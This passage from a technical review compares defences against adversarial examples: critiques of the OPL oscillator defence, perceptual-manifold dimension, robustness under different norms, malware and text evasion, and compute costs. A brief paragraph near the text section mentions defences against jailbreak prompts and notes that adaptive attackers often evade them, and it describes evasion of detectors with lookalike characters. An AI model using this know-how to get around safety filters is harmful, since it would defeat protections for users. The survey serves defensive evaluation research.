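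The transfer attack is the most serious problem. Habibi and colleagues computed adversarial examples on an ordinary ResNet-50 and tried them on OPL. Accuracy fell to 70.59%, six points lower than under the white-box attack, which had full access to OPL's gradients. Under the $L_2$ budget, accuracy was also lower on transferred examples (78.52%) than under the white-box attack (82.11%). An attacker with full access should do at least as well as one without it. In the earlier tests of gradient penalties, for instance, examples from another network were much weaker than direct attacks.

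The transfer results also cast doubt on the benefit of pretraining. Pretraining raised accuracy by 11.65 points under the white-box attack, but by only 3.5 points under the $L_\infty$ transfer attack, from 67.05% to 70.59%. Much of the apparent gain may come from gradients becoming harder for the white-box attack to use.

An attacker can try both methods on every image and keep whichever works. OPL's accuracy would be about 60% if the two attacks fooled none of the same images, and about 71% if they fooled as many of the same images as possible. Both figures are below the leading network's 73.71%. Habibi and colleagues acknowledge that 76.63% is not a worst-case figure and that stronger adaptive attacks may lower it.

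The results may also be hard to reproduce. The paper's appendix lists two runs with identical settings, but one had 75.85% robust accuracy and the other 30.13%. The second had the higher clean accuracy, at 89.61%. Either the runs differed in a setting the table omits, or training sometimes produces a far less robust network. The five main runs varied much less, with a standard deviation of 0.76 points.

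Habibi and colleagues say that their scores are not directly comparable with those on RobustBench, because the leaderboard uses the standard version of AutoAttack. They say that training compute is not directly comparable either, because the systems differ in architecture, data and testing. They also note that other randomised defences differ in architecture and attack details, but they still claim a lead over DiffPure by using DiffPure's outdated figure.

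No one outside the team seems to have published an attack on OPL yet, but this means little because the paper is only weeks old. Images that fool the original oscillator network at a budget of 64/255 look like the class it mistakes them for, which is usually a good sign. However, the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" defence showed similar behaviour and still failed.

Several further tests would help separate robustness from masking.

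- Start PGD from the transferred examples that already fool the network. A working attack should keep these successes and add more.
- Run the standard AutoAttack, including Square Attack, on the variant with fixed starting angles.
- Average the gradient over at least 100 draws instead of 20.
- Run the real network forwards, but compute the gradient as if the projection were absent. Attacks succeed almost completely against networks trained without the projection, so this gradient may be more useful.
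- Raise the $L_\infty$ budget above 8/255, the only one Habibi and colleagues report, until accuracy reaches zero.
- Check that the attack succeeds on a modified copy that is certain to have adversarial examples nearby.

### The exponential misalignment argument

In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) give a reason to doubt that any local change to a network's units will be enough to make it robust. They define a class's perceptual manifold as the set of all possible images that a network assigns to that class with more than 90% confidence. An ordinary network's manifold for "cat" contains photographs of cats and vast numbers of images that look like noise. If the manifold spreads in almost every direction through the space of images, any picture of a dog is likely to be close to an image that the network confidently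 classifies as a cat.

To sample the set, they start from random noise and follow the gradient until the network is confident enough. They then measure how many directions the samples spread in, using the participation ratio

$$d = \frac{\big(\sum_j \lambda_j\big)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2},$$

where $\lambda_j$ is the variance of the samples along direction $j$. If the variance is equal in ten directions and zero in the rest, $d$ is 10. If it is equal in all 3,072 directions of a CIFAR-10 image, $d$ is 3,072.

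| Images | Participation ratio | Number of pixel values |
|---|---|---|
| Natural CIFAR-10 images of one class | About 10 | 3,072 |
| Standard CIFAR-10 network, 0% robust accuracy | About 3,060 | 3,072 |
| Most robust CIFAR-10 networks tested | About 250 | 3,072 |
| Natural ImageNet images of one class | About 20 | 150,528 |
| Standard ImageNet network, 0% robust accuracy | Over 130,000 | 150,528 |

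Volume usually grows exponentially with dimension, so a gap between 10 and 3,060 dimensions means the network accepts exponentially more images than people would. Salvatore and colleagues call this exponential misalignment. Across 18 CIFAR-10 networks, those with higher robust accuracy had perceptual manifolds with lower participation ratios, and random images lay further from these manifolds. Samples were recognisable as animals only for the most robust networks, and only for classes with low participation ratios, such as deer at 80.

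They also model the manifold as a $d$-dimensional ellipsoid placed at random among images with $D$ pixel values. The expected squared distance from a random image to it is about

$$\frac{D-d}{6}+\max\Big(0,\sqrt{d/6}-R\Big)^2,$$

where $R$ is the ellipsoid's typical radius. In simulations with $D=3072$, the squared distance fell from about 500 for low-dimensional ellipsoids to about 50 for full-dimensional ones. That is still a distance of about 7, against a standard $L_2$ budget of 0.5. The model explains why dimension matters, but not why such tiny perturbations succeed.

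The measurements of dimension and distance also partly overlap. Sampling starts from noise, so if a network becomes confident after a very small change, the samples are still mostly noise and their participation ratio is bound to be high. The 90% confidence threshold is also not equivalent across networks, because robust networks usually have only 60–70% confidence on test images they classify correctly, while standard ones often exceed 95%. One network with 43.21% robust accuracy had participation ratios between 1,397 and 3,016, so a network can gain considerable robustness while its manifolds still spread in thousands of directions.

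The results are evidence against relying on pretraining alone. CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions on a massive dataset, had a ratio above 135,000 for full-sized images. The ratio was about the same whether the text was "a photo of a bedroom" or a string of random letters.

The argument implies that an architecture must shrink the set of images each class accepts. Restricting each oscillator to a circle doesn't obviously do this. OPL has 64 oscillators at each location, so even an 8×8 grid of locations would have 4,096 angles, more than the number of pixel values in the image.

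Salvatore and colleagues did not measure any oscillator networks, and they excluded models that mask their gradients because sampling them would take far more computation. If OPL is as robust as Habibi and colleagues report, its participation ratio should be no higher than that of the best adversarially trained networks, which is about 250. The variant with fixed starting angles would be the easiest to measure. Masked gradients could stall the search for confident images and make the manifold look further away than it is, so the measurement would also need a gradient-free search.

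## Attacks the defence was not designed for

Most of the re-evaluations described so far used stronger attacks, which make the kind of change the defender planned for but search for it more thoroughly or have a larger budget. Other attacks make changes the defender did not plan for, such as moving pixels, adding fog or covering part of the image.

If a stronger attack within the same perturbation budget fools the model on inputs counted as robust, the reported robust accuracy was too high. An attack that uses a larger budget or a different kind of perturbation can fool the model even if the reported figure was correct.

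Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2023), in *MultiRobustBench*, compare the attacks a defender knows about during training with those that occur at test time. Sometimes the two sets don't overlap, as when the defender prepares for tiny changes to every pixel and the attacker covers part of the image with a patch. For image classification, the researchers consider it more realistic to assume the defender knows some of the attacks, because attackers can keep using old methods while inventing new ones.

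### Converting between norms

For an image with $d$ pixel values, every change $\delta$ satisfies

$$\|\delta\|_\infty \le \|\delta\|_2 \le \sqrt{d}\,\|\delta\|_\infty, \qquad \|\delta\|_2 \le \|\delta\|_1 \le \sqrt{d}\,\|\delta\|_2.$$

A CIFAR-10 image has $d = 3072$ values, so changing every value by 8/255 moves the image a Euclidean distance of $\sqrt{d} \times 8/255$, or about 1.74. A smoothing certificate with an $L_2$ radius of 0.64 does not cover that change. If the attacker can alter every value, the certificate covers changes of at most $0.64/\sqrt{d}$, or about 2.9/255, per value.

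The gap is wider for larger images. Brightening every value of an ImageNet image by one level changes it by a distance of 388/255, or about 1.5. This is about three times the radius of 0.5 at which Cohen and colleagues certified about half of the images.

An $L_\infty$ certificate also excludes some changes that are small in Euclidean length. A certificate with radius 8/255 does not cover a change of 9/255 to one input value, although the Euclidean length of that change is only 0.035. The table shows what three certificates for a CIFAR-10 image guarantee in each norm.

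| Certificate | Largest $L_1$ budget covered | Largest $L_2$ budget covered | Largest $L_\infty$ budget covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| $L_1$, radius 12 | 12 | 0.22 | 1.0/255 |
| $L_2$, radius 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 2.9/255 |
| $L_\infty$, radius 8/255 | 0.031 | 0.031 | 8/255 |

A classifier can be robust in one norm and weak in another. For example, two linear classifiers might both have a margin of 1 on an image with 3,072 values. The first gives every value a weight of 0.01, and the second gives 30 values a weight of 1 and the rest zero weight. Under $L_\infty$, the attacker needs a budget of 8.3/255 for the first and 8.5/255 for the second, so an $L_\infty$ test would rate them about equally. Under $L_2$, the shortest successful change is 1.80 for the first and 0.18 for the second. Under $L_1$, the budgets are 100 and 1, so changing one of the 30 values from black to full brightness is enough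 to move the image to the second classifier's decision boundary.

Some changes that hardly affect what a person sees are very large in every norm. If a CIFAR-10 image consists of black and white stripes one pixel wide, shifting it sideways by one pixel changes every value by its full range, a Euclidean distance of 55. A patch of 5×5 pixels contains 75 values and can move an image by up to 8.7. Certificates with radii below 1 do not cover changes of either size.

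### Which defences assume a norm

A defence is often designed for a particular norm. For example, smoothing with Gaussian noise gives an $L_2$ certificate, while *Towards Bridging the gap between Empirical and Certified Robustness against Adversarial Examples* (2021) notes that uniform noise can give an $L_1$ certificate.

| Defence | Does the mechanism assume a norm? |
|---|---|
| Deleting hard samples | Not if it ranks them by error or confidence; EasyCore uses the $L_2$ length of the gradient |
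| Deleting samples by influence | Yes, through the attack used to compute the scores |
| Gradient penalties | Yes: the sum of absolute values for $L_\infty$, the Euclidean length for $L_2$ |
| Lipschitz layers | Yes, usually $L_2$ |
| Interval bounds | Yes, $L_\infty$, because the set of allowed images is a box |
| Randomized smoothing | Yes, through the choice of noise |
| Diffusion purification | Not in training, but the defender may tune the amount of noise to a particular budget |
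| Detectors | It depends on the property they check |
| Oscillator networks and pretraining | No |

A defence that assumes no norm could in principle resist many kinds of change, but attackers may still find a kind that works.

### Benchmarks with several attacks

The *RobustBench* leaderboard (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) scores robustness to $L_\infty$ attacks, $L_2$ attacks and common corruptions separately, so a high rank in one does not show how robust a network is to the others.

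Dai and colleagues tested 16 defended CIFAR-10 networks on nine types of attack at 20 strengths each. These included attacks bounded by the three usual norms, colour shifts, small movements of pixels, elastic distortions and changes to the image's JPEG encoding. They scored each network's accuracy under an attack as a percentage of the accuracy of a small network trained specifically against that attack.

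The best average score was 67.76, from a network trained on $L_1$, $L_2$ and $L_\infty$ attacks with extra data. Dai and colleagues also took each network's lowest score, and the highest of these was 3.30. Every network was therefore less accurate than random guessing among ten classes under at least one attack. Attacks that move pixels were generally the hardest to resist.

Nearly all the leading networks used adversarial training. The exception was a network trained on ordinary images with a penalty on differences in which neurons are active. It ranked third on lowest score, at 2.47, and between fourth and sixth on average score, although its clean accuracy was only 72.14%. So an alternative can compete with adversarial training on unseen attacks, but here both failed the worst-case test. The benchmark excludes randomised defences, so it has no results for smoothing or most purifiers.

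*Auto-ART* (2026), a review of robustness testing, still cites this benchmark as evidence that average gains can hide catastrophic worst cases.

In *OODRobustBench*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested 706 robust networks with six attacks that the networks had not seen in training. One used a larger budget and another a different norm. Two limited the change by a learned measure of how different images look to people. Of the last two, one altered colours and the other moved pixels. On average, robust accuracy fell by 18 points for CIFAR-10 networks designed for $L_\infty$, 42 points for those designed for $L_2$ and 22 points for ImageNet networks designed for $L_\infty$.

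Robustness within a norm poorly predicted robustness against changes that no norm limits. The network with the highest robust accuracy on its intended attack, at 70.7%, averaged 35.8% on the unseen attacks. Another adversarially trained network had only 53.8% on the intended attack but averaged 46.2% on the unseen attacks.

Li, Wang and colleagues also looked for techniques that make a network perform better on new attacks and unfamiliar images than its ordinary robust accuracy predicts. Larger models, newer architectures, extra data and pretraining without labels had little or no benefit. The promising techniques were forms of adversarial training.

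### Ordinary training against optimised fog and snow

*Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) evaluated networks, including several trained without adversarial examples, against six attacks: $L_1$ changes, elastic distortion, changes to the JPEG encoding, fog, snow and a striped texture called Gabor noise. The attacker optimised each one using the network's gradients, for example by choosing the direction of the snow and the brightness of the flakes. Random versions of the paper's new attacks did far less harm than the optimised ones.

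As in the previous benchmark, a score of 100 means matching the best accuracy from adversarial training against the same attack. The last column averages over the six attacks at several strengths.

| Training | Clean accuracy | $L_\infty$ score | Score on the six other attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | 94.2% | 2.7 | 13.2 |
| Images redrawn in other artistic styles | 94.6% | 2.9 | 14.6 |
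| Gaussian noise on small parts of the image | 93.6% | 4.5 | 16.2 |
| Larger network pretrained on about a billion images | 97.1% | 3.0 | 19.0 |
| AugMix, which blends several random alterations of an image | 95.1% | 6.1 | 23.2 |
| $L_\infty$ adversarial training, 8/255 | 79.8% | 82.6 | 42.2 |
| $L_2$ adversarial training, best setting | 76.8% | 79.6 | 50.7 |

The clean accuracies are not directly comparable, because the adversarially trained networks learned from only 100 ImageNet classes. An ordinary network trained on those classes had 86.7% clean accuracy and a score of 14.0.

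AugMix improved the average score by ten points without reducing clean accuracy. It helped with snow, fog and elastic distortion, but not with the JPEG attack, where it scored 1.8, the same as the ordinary network. Adversarial training gave much higher average scores, although it used none of the six test attacks in training.

Adversarial training with larger perturbations in one norm can eventually reduce robustness to other attacks. Raising the $L_\infty$ training budget from 4/255 to 32/255 increased the $L_\infty$ score from 72.1 to 88.1, but lowered the average score on the other attacks from 42.3 to 31.8. Testing only against $L_\infty$ attacks would have made the larger budget look better.

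### Purification under other norms

Li, Sun and colleagues, who designed the purifier ADBM, compared purification with adversarial training on CIFAR-10, using attacks bounded in three norms. Their $L_1$ budget of 12 lets the attacker switch 12 of an image's 3,072 values from black to full brightness, or change all of them by about one level each. The adversarial training had used only $L_\infty$ attacks.

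| Defence | Clean | $L_\infty$, 8/255 | $L_1$, 12 | $L_2$, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, best under $L_\infty$ | 93.25% | 70.72% | 8.48% | 28.98% |
| Adversarial training, best under $L_1$ and $L_2$ | 88.54% | 64.26% | 12.06% | 32.29% |
| DiffPure | 92.5% | 42.2% | 44.3% | 60.8% |
| DiffPure steered to stay close to the input | 93.16% | 22.07% | 28.71% | 35.74% |

DiffPure's accuracy is more than 28 points below the adversarially trained network's under the norm that network was trained on, and more than 30 points above it under the other two. If an attacker can choose any of the three norms for each image, the adversarially trained network's accuracy is at most 8.48% and DiffPure's is at most 42.2%. DiffPure's true accuracy could be much lower, because the three attacks may succeed on different images.

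This is the best evidence that an alternative can offer something adversarial training doesn't. One likely reason is that the diffusion model learned what images look like without fitting any particular set of perturbations. The comparison used different attacks, AutoAttack for the adversarially trained networks and PGD with averaged gradients for the purifiers, but each was the more effective attack on that kind of defence.

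The advantage depends on the dataset and the attack. On CIFAR-100, *AMRM-Pure* (2026) lists DiffPure at only 13.51% under the $L_1$ budget and 27.53% under the $L_2$ budget. Diffusion purification assumes no norm, but this did not protect it from the smooth perturbations that Kassis and colleagues designed.

*Defending Against Frequency-Based Attacks with Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that purification resisted unseen changes to an image's frequencies better than adversarial training and lost less clean accuracy. Li, Sun and colleagues found that ADBM did better against patches than DiffPure or adversarial training. But the attackers in the patch tests had no access to the defence's gradients, and ADBM itself trains on adversarial examples.

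### Certificates in bad weather

A smoothing certificate is still valid on a foggy photograph, but it covers small changes to that photograph, not the change from clear weather to fog. In *Certified Adversarial Defenses Meet Out-of-Distribution Corruptions*, Sun, Mehra and colleagues (2021) found that blur, weather and changes in contrast reduced the average certified radius on CIFAR-10 by up to 56%, counting misclassified images as zero. The radius fell less under pixel noise and other fine-grained corruptions.

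Training with pixel noise probably makes a network ignore fine detail and rely on broad patterns, which fog alters. Sun and colleagues added training images with randomly altered broad and fine patterns, which raised certified robustness on corrupted images by an average of 18.3% compared with other ways of varying the training images.

A defender who knows the kind of change in advance can smooth over that change instead of over pixels. Suppose an attacker can make the whole image brighter or darker by an amount $a$. The system classifies many copies with random brightness shifts and takes a vote. Ignoring values that reach black or white, two shifts simply add up, so the earlier derivation applies to the single number $a$:

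$$|a| < \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p).$$

With $\sigma = 0.2$ and 90% of the votes, the certificate covers any shift up to 0.256. On a CIFAR-10 image, a shift of 0.256 has a Euclidean length of 14.2, more than 20 times the 0.64 radius in the pixel example. But the certificate does not cover any change that differs from pixel to pixel.

*GSmooth* (2022) extends smoothing to more complicated transformations such as zoomed blur. Its accuracy under an adaptive attack was always higher than its certified accuracy. The paper cites this as evidence that the certificates are tight, but any valid certificate should give that result. Only a small gap between the two accuracies would show that the certificates are tight.

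Adversarial training has a similar problem when the changes to the images vary in more than one way. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) trained networks on images covered with semi-transparent geometric patterns. The networks learned to handle new shapes but not new colours.

The same study found that DINOv2-G, a large model pretrained without labels, misclassified an average of only 10.3% of the images it had originally got right. None of the study's attacks used the model's gradients. Kang and colleagues tested attacks that did, and pretraining on a billion images raised the score only from 13.4 to 19.0. The models and attacks differ, but pretraining seems to help more with unusual images than against an attacker who searches for weaknesses.

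### Programs and network traffic

A malware detector usually converts a program into features, such as its length and the libraries it imports, and classifies those. The attacker has to change the program itself without breaking it. Eykholt, Lee and colleagues (2023) point out in *URET* that the conversion has no usable gradient, that many features can take only certain values, and that features can depend on one another. In network traffic, for example, sending more packets also changes the number of bytes.

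A norm is a poor measure of changes to a program. Adding a megabyte of unused data makes a program much longer but doesn't change what it does. Changing one import may barely alter the program's features but stop it from running. A norm ball around the features therefore includes programs that can't exist or run, and excludes many that an attacker could use.

Eykholt and colleagues instead give the attacker a list of changes that preserve the program's function. The attacker then searches for a sequence of them that fools the detector. The search needs no gradients, so hiding them would not stop it. In one test, these attacks reduced an undefended model's accuracy to 19%. Adversarial training on perturbed features raised this only to 29% and lowered accuracy on clean inputs from 92% to 82%, because the training examples did not resemble real attacks.

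Monotonic classifiers do not need a norm to limit the size of the attacker's changes. They are built so that adding a feature never lowers the malware score. Some attackers can only add features, since removing one might break the program, and these attackers cannot lower the score however many features they add.

Suppose a detector adds 2 points if a program encrypts files and 1 if it contacts an unknown server, subtracts 2 if it uses a common graphics library, and raises an alarm if the total is above 1. Malware that encrypts files and contacts a server scores 3. Adding the library lowers this to 1, and the malware passes. In a monotonic detector, adding a feature can never lower the score, so the malware still scores 3. But a legitimate backup program with all three features also scores 3 and causes a false alarm. The guarantee covers only added features, so it fails if the attacker can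 remove or disguise one, for instance by encrypting files in a way the detector does not recognise.

Feature selection removes features that attackers can easily manipulate, such as file length. It works to the extent that the remaining features are hard to change without breaking the attack. Removing features just because they are redundant can make evasion easier. Suppose a detector adds 1 point for each of ten signs of malware and flags any program scoring above 5. A program with all ten signs has to hide five to pass. If the defender keeps only two of the signs and makes each worth 5 points, the program has to hide only one.

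Daily retraining, described earlier, helps intrusion detectors only against attacks computed on an out-of-date model.

### Text and prompts

Text has no natural norm either, and attackers can change letters, words or whole sentences. In *Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content*, Chai, Liu and colleagues (2025) cite a test in which lookalike and invisible characters lowered a hate-speech detector's accuracy from 91.8% to 13.1%. They argue that defences built for one level of text often fail at another. For instance, a spelling corrector would not catch a threat reworded as a euphemism.

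Their own method resembles smoothing but uses rewritten text instead of noise. A language model rewrites a message several times without changing its meaning, the detector scores the original and each rewrite, and the system averages the scores. Suppose the detector gives an altered threat a 20% chance of being harmful but gives each of four rewrites 80%. The average of the five scores is 68%, so the system flags the message.

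Rewriting a text in several ways works as a defence if the detector recognises most of the rewritten versions. Rewriting should remove lookalike letters, but it may preserve a euphemism such as "I would love to send you to heaven today". An attacker who knows the system can also look for wording that still evades the detector after rewriting. Chai and colleagues prove that the chance of correct detection has a lower bound that rises with the number of versions, but the proof assumes that the detector generally performs well on those versions. Their full system also uses adversarial training and several detectors, so its results do not show what rewriting achieves alone.

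Developers use similar defences against prompts written to make a language model ignore its safety rules. Filters reject suspicious prompts, paraphrasing rewrites a prompt before the model processes it, and smoothing runs the model on several randomly altered copies of the prompt and combines the results. These defences can block attacks that were not designed to evade them, but attackers who adapt to them have often succeeded.

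## What each defence costs to train and to run

Several alternatives to adversarial training need more computation than it does once the model is in use, despite its reputation for being computationally demanding. The computation happens at different times, so it helps to consider four stages separately: preparing the data, training the network, answering a query and certifying the answer.

One unit of compute here is a forward and backward pass of the network on one sample, which is what ordinary training needs each time it uses an image. In each layer, the forward pass does one large multiplication and the backward pass does two, one for the gradient of the layer's weights and one for the gradient that the previous layer needs. One unit therefore equals about three forward passes.

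With ten PGD steps, adversarial training costs about 11 units per sample.

### Counting the passes

The table gives the first two compute requirements as multiples of one ordinary training run on the full dataset, and the last two in forward passes per image. A dash means the defence provides no certificate.

| Defence | Preparing the data | Training | Answering a query | Certifying an answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
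| None (ordinary training) | 0 | 1 | 1 | – |
| Adversarial training, one step | 0 | 2 | 1 | – |
| Adversarial training, ten steps | 0 | 11 | 1 | – |
| EasyCore, keeping 60% of the images | 2 | 0.6 | 1 | – |
| Deleting 2.5% of samples by influence | About 1 | About 1 | 1 | – |
| Gradient penalty | 0 | 2.5 | 1 | – |
| Interval bounds | 0 | 2 to 3 | 1 | About 2 |
| Lipschitz layers | 0 | About 1.1 | 1 | No extra pass |
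| Randomized smoothing | 0 | 1 | 100 to 10,000 | 100,100 |
| Diffusion purification, 100 steps | 0 | 1, plus the diffusion model | 101 | – |

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues count five forward or backward passes per batch for the gradient penalty, compared with two for ordinary training. Interval training takes twice the work of ordinary training because every layer multiplies both the centre and the half-widths of the box by a matrix. Also computing the ordinary loss raises this to three times the work.

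The figure for Lipschitz layers is based on the 10% slowdown that the Orthogonium library reports on ImageNet. Other ways of building these layers differ in speed and memory use, which *1-Lipschitz Layers Compared* (Prach, Brau and colleagues, 2024) compares along with certified robustness. After training, the defender can compute the orthogonal matrices once and store them, so a query takes no more computation than usual.

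A purifier doesn't change the compute needed to train the classifier, but someone has to train the diffusion model. If that model is much larger than the classifier, a query takes much more compute than 101 passes through the classifier.

### Measured times

Timings agree with these counts for some networks and not for others. Johnson and Rim timed adversarial training of a small MNIST network on one RTX 3090, a consumer graphics card. With $K$ attack steps, an epoch took about

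$$T(K) \approx 5.4 + 2.65K \text{ seconds}.$$

Training with ten attack steps took 32.3 seconds per epoch, six times the 5.4 seconds of ordinary training. Each attack step took half as long as an ordinary training pass; if each had taken as long as a full pass, the total would have been 11 times ordinary training. One likely reason is that an attack doesn't need the gradient with respect to the weights, and skipping it reduces a step to two thirds of the computation of an ordinary pass. Training with Johnson and Rim's own penalty took 12.7 seconds per epoch, 2.4 times as long as ordinary training.

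On a larger network, the count almost exactly matched the measured training times. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained the Swin-B transformer on eight V100 cards. A batch took 0.749 seconds with ordinary training, 1.848 seconds with the gradient penalty (2.47 times as long) and 2.943 seconds with three-step adversarial training (3.93 times as long). Counting gave ratios of 2.5 and 4. The figure of 11 units for ten steps is therefore realistic for some systems and nearly double the real figure for others.

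These times don't include training the starting weights. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues began with a network that somebody else had trained normally, so they could train for 100 epochs instead of 300. This shortened a run from about three weeks to one.

A week on eight cards is about 1,340 card-hours, compared with 132 for the ImageNet model in *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness*. The networks, cards and robust accuracies differ, so the tenfold gap is only weak evidence of which penalty is more efficient.

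### Preparing the data

EasyCore deletes 40% of the training images but still takes about 2.6 times as much compute as ordinary training. The defender first trains a network on the full dataset, which takes as much compute as one ordinary run. Computing every image's gradient after every epoch takes about as much again, and training on the remaining 60% of the images takes 0.6 times as much.

The scores are reusable, so the preparation compute per network falls as a defender trains more networks on the same data. With $n$ networks, each takes the equivalent of $2/n + 0.6$ ordinary training runs on the full dataset, which equals one ordinary run at five networks and is lower beyond that. With ten-step adversarial training on the chosen images, a single network takes 2 + 0.6 × 11 = 8.6 runs, compared with 11 for the full dataset.

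Ramesh and colleagues, who used an H200 card for CIFAR-10, leave out preparation when they compare EasyCore's running time with that of another selection method. The other method chooses its images after 30 epochs of adversarial training on the full dataset. At 11 units per sample, that preparation takes as much computation as 330 ordinary epochs. EasyCore's preparation would equal 200 ordinary epochs if its scoring run lasted 100 epochs. The comparison therefore probably understates EasyCore's advantage over this method, even though it also omits the largest part of EasyCore's computation.

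Choosing which training images to delete can take longer than the deletion saves. *Large-Scale Dataset Pruning in Adversarial Training through Data Importance Extrapolation* (Nieth, Altstidl and colleagues, 2024) scores each CIFAR-10 image by how much the network's confidence in the correct label fluctuates during training. The scores that worked best were computed on attacked images during a full adversarial training run of 300 epochs. Deleting a quarter of the images then made the next run 1.55 times faster and lowered robust accuracy at 8/255 from 54.19% to 52.58%.

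Producing only one network with this method takes the computation of 1.65 adversarial runs instead of one, and the method saves computation only from the third network onward. Training on three quarters of the images should give a speed-up of only 1.33, so something else must contribute to the reported 1.55, perhaps a run that reached its best validation result earlier.

Nieth and colleagues reduced the scoring needed for large synthetic datasets by scoring 100,000 generated images and estimating the scores of 2 million others from their nearest neighbours. Training on half of the 2 million, chosen by score with the classes balanced, gave 63.56% robust accuracy. A random half gave 63.13% and needed no scores. When they deleted half of the original CIFAR-10 images instead, deleting by score did worse than deleting at random, at 41.04% against 44.93%.

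Influence estimates need one gradient per training sample, which adds 1/200 to the compute of a 200-epoch run. The Hessian is the most demanding part. A linear classifier with 512 inputs and ten classes has 5,130 weights, so its Hessian has about 26 million entries and fits easily in memory. A network with 11 million weights would need about 500 terabytes to store its Hessian, so defenders approximate it or compute it for only the last layer. The table's total of about two runs assumes that the Hessian step takes little compute.

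### Answering queries and certifying answers

Lipschitz networks have the lowest certification bill, because the forward pass that answers the query also provides the certificate.

The number of votes smoothing needs rises steeply with the radius the defender wants to certify. If $\sigma$ is 0.5, the permitted chance of error is 0.1% and every vote agrees, a radius of 1.0 takes about 300 votes, 1.5 takes 5,100, 2.0 takes 218,000 and 2.5 takes 24 million. Lowering the chance of error to one in a million doubles these numbers. If some votes disagree, certification needs more of them or the radius becomes unattainable.

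Complete verification can take longer still. As Brau and colleagues explain, it is NP-complete for ReLU networks, so the worst-case running time of every known method grows very quickly with network size. At the limit of 1,000 seconds per image used in the α,β-CROWN tests described earlier, verifying a test set of 10,000 images could take 116 days on one machine.

Defences that use the same number of passes can also take very different amounts of time. The noisy copies in a smoothing vote are independent, so a defender with enough hardware can run them at once. A purifier's 100 steps have to run one after another, because each starts from the image the previous step produced.

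A defence that is slow to query also takes a lot of compute to test. An exact-gradient attack on DiffPure with 200 PGD steps, 20 random draws and 100 denoising steps needs at least 400,000 units per image. Attacking 512 images, the number in DiffPure's original evaluation, would take about 205 million units, compared with 110 million for ten-step adversarial training of a CIFAR-10 network for 200 epochs.

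### When slow queries use up the saving

Training for 200 epochs on CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images takes 10 million sample passes. Adversarial training with ten attack steps per sample adds 100 million forward-and-backward passes, which take about as much compute as 300 million forward passes. A defence that avoids adversarial training saves this compute once, but must run any extra passes it needs on every query.

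With $N$ images, $E$ epochs, $K$ attack steps and $m$ forward passes per query, the saving runs out after about

$$Q = \frac{3NEK}{m-1}$$

queries. The 1 in the denominator is the pass that an ordinary classifier would need anyway.

| Forward passes per query | Queries until the saving runs out |
|---|---|
| 101 (100-step purification) | 3 million |
| 1,000 (smoothing, label only) | 300,000 |
| 100,000 (smoothing, with a certificate) | 3,000 |

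A service that receives ten queries a second would reach 300,000 queries in a little over eight hours and 3,000 in five minutes. If each attack step takes half a unit, as it did on Johnson and Rim's hardware, the saving runs out in half the time. Gradient penalties and Lipschitz layers add no computation to a query, so any saving in training is permanent.

Defences with slow queries but quick training compare better if the developer retrains often or the model gets little use. A hospital that certifies 20 scans a day would take five months to reach the break-even point of 3,000 queries. If a developer trains twenty versions of a model before releasing one, the break-even points rise twentyfold, to 6 million queries for smoothing without certificates and 60,000 with them.

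### The cheapest and the most expensive adversarial training

Adversarial training isn't always the slowest option, even when only training time is counted. With one attack step, it took Johnson and Rim 7.8 seconds per epoch, 1.4 times as long as ordinary training. Their own penalty, the ordinary gradient penalty and EasyCore for a single network all took longer.

Researchers have reduced the computation needed for one-step training in two main ways. The fast version starts from a random point within the perturbation budget and takes a single FGSM step, which counts as two units of computation. The "free" version uses the same backward pass to update both the perturbation and the weights, so each pass counts as one unit. If it repeats every batch eight times and trains for an eighth as many epochs, the total is about the same as for ordinary training.

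The collapse of one-step training described earlier, known as catastrophic overfitting, can be sudden. Li and colleagues describe how robust accuracy against PGD rises early in training and then drops to zero. One remedy penalises the network when its gradients at nearby points differ, but the penalty takes extra computation, so one-step training saves less.

The adversarially trained network with 73.71% robust accuracy on RobustBench took $1.43 \times 10^{21}$ arithmetic operations to train. The same amount of computation would produce about 14 million certified answers from a smoothing defence whose forward pass takes a billion operations, compared with 3,000 in the CIFAR-10 example.

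Preparing its 300 million synthetic images also takes compute. A generator that takes 20 forward passes per image, for instance, would need 6 billion passes, twenty times as many as the attack steps add in the CIFAR-10 example.

*Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* compares that network with Oscillatory Predictive Learning (OPL), which took $3.99 \times 10^{18}$ operations, or 358 times fewer. The paper's appendix attributes the difference to OPL not using adversarial examples, but leaving out ten attack steps would reduce the number of operations by a factor of only about 11. If the larger run used ten steps, the remaining factor of about 33 must come from OPL's smaller network and dataset. Using a smaller network and dataset would also reduce the compute needed for adversarial training.

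OPL's designers offer the comparison only as context, not as a measure of relative efficiency. OPL's pretraining also takes substantial computation, since the same kind of oscillator network without pretraining took $1.19 \times 10^{18}$ operations, less than a third as many as OPL.

More computation alone seems unlikely to solve the problem. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) estimates that adversarial training would need about $10^{30}$ operations to match human accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 images. That is about 700 million times what the network that reached 73.71% needed, and would take 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest graphics cards of the time. People reach only about 90%, because some attacked images no longer fit their original labels. An extrapolation this long is very uncertain, but it suggests that a more efficient alternative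 would be most useful at accuracies far above today's.

### Comparing costs at equal robust accuracy

Ordinary training uses one unit of computation per sample and gives no robust accuracy at 8/255, so a low computation figure means little unless the robust accuracy is also reported. Adversarial training also needs less computation when a developer accepts less robustness. A fair comparison measures how much computation each defence needs to reach the same robust accuracy against the same attack with the same perturbation budget.

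The table shows Li and colleagues' results for three networks with the same architecture, each trained on CIFAR-10 for 100 epochs. Bullet-Train is a variant of adversarial training that sorts images into groups and spends less computation on some of them.

| Training | Seconds per epoch | Accuracy under AutoAttack, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Full adversarial training | 416.20 | 49.06% |
| Bullet-Train | 193.06 | 47.93% |
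| A changing 30% of the images | 120.70 | 41.61% |

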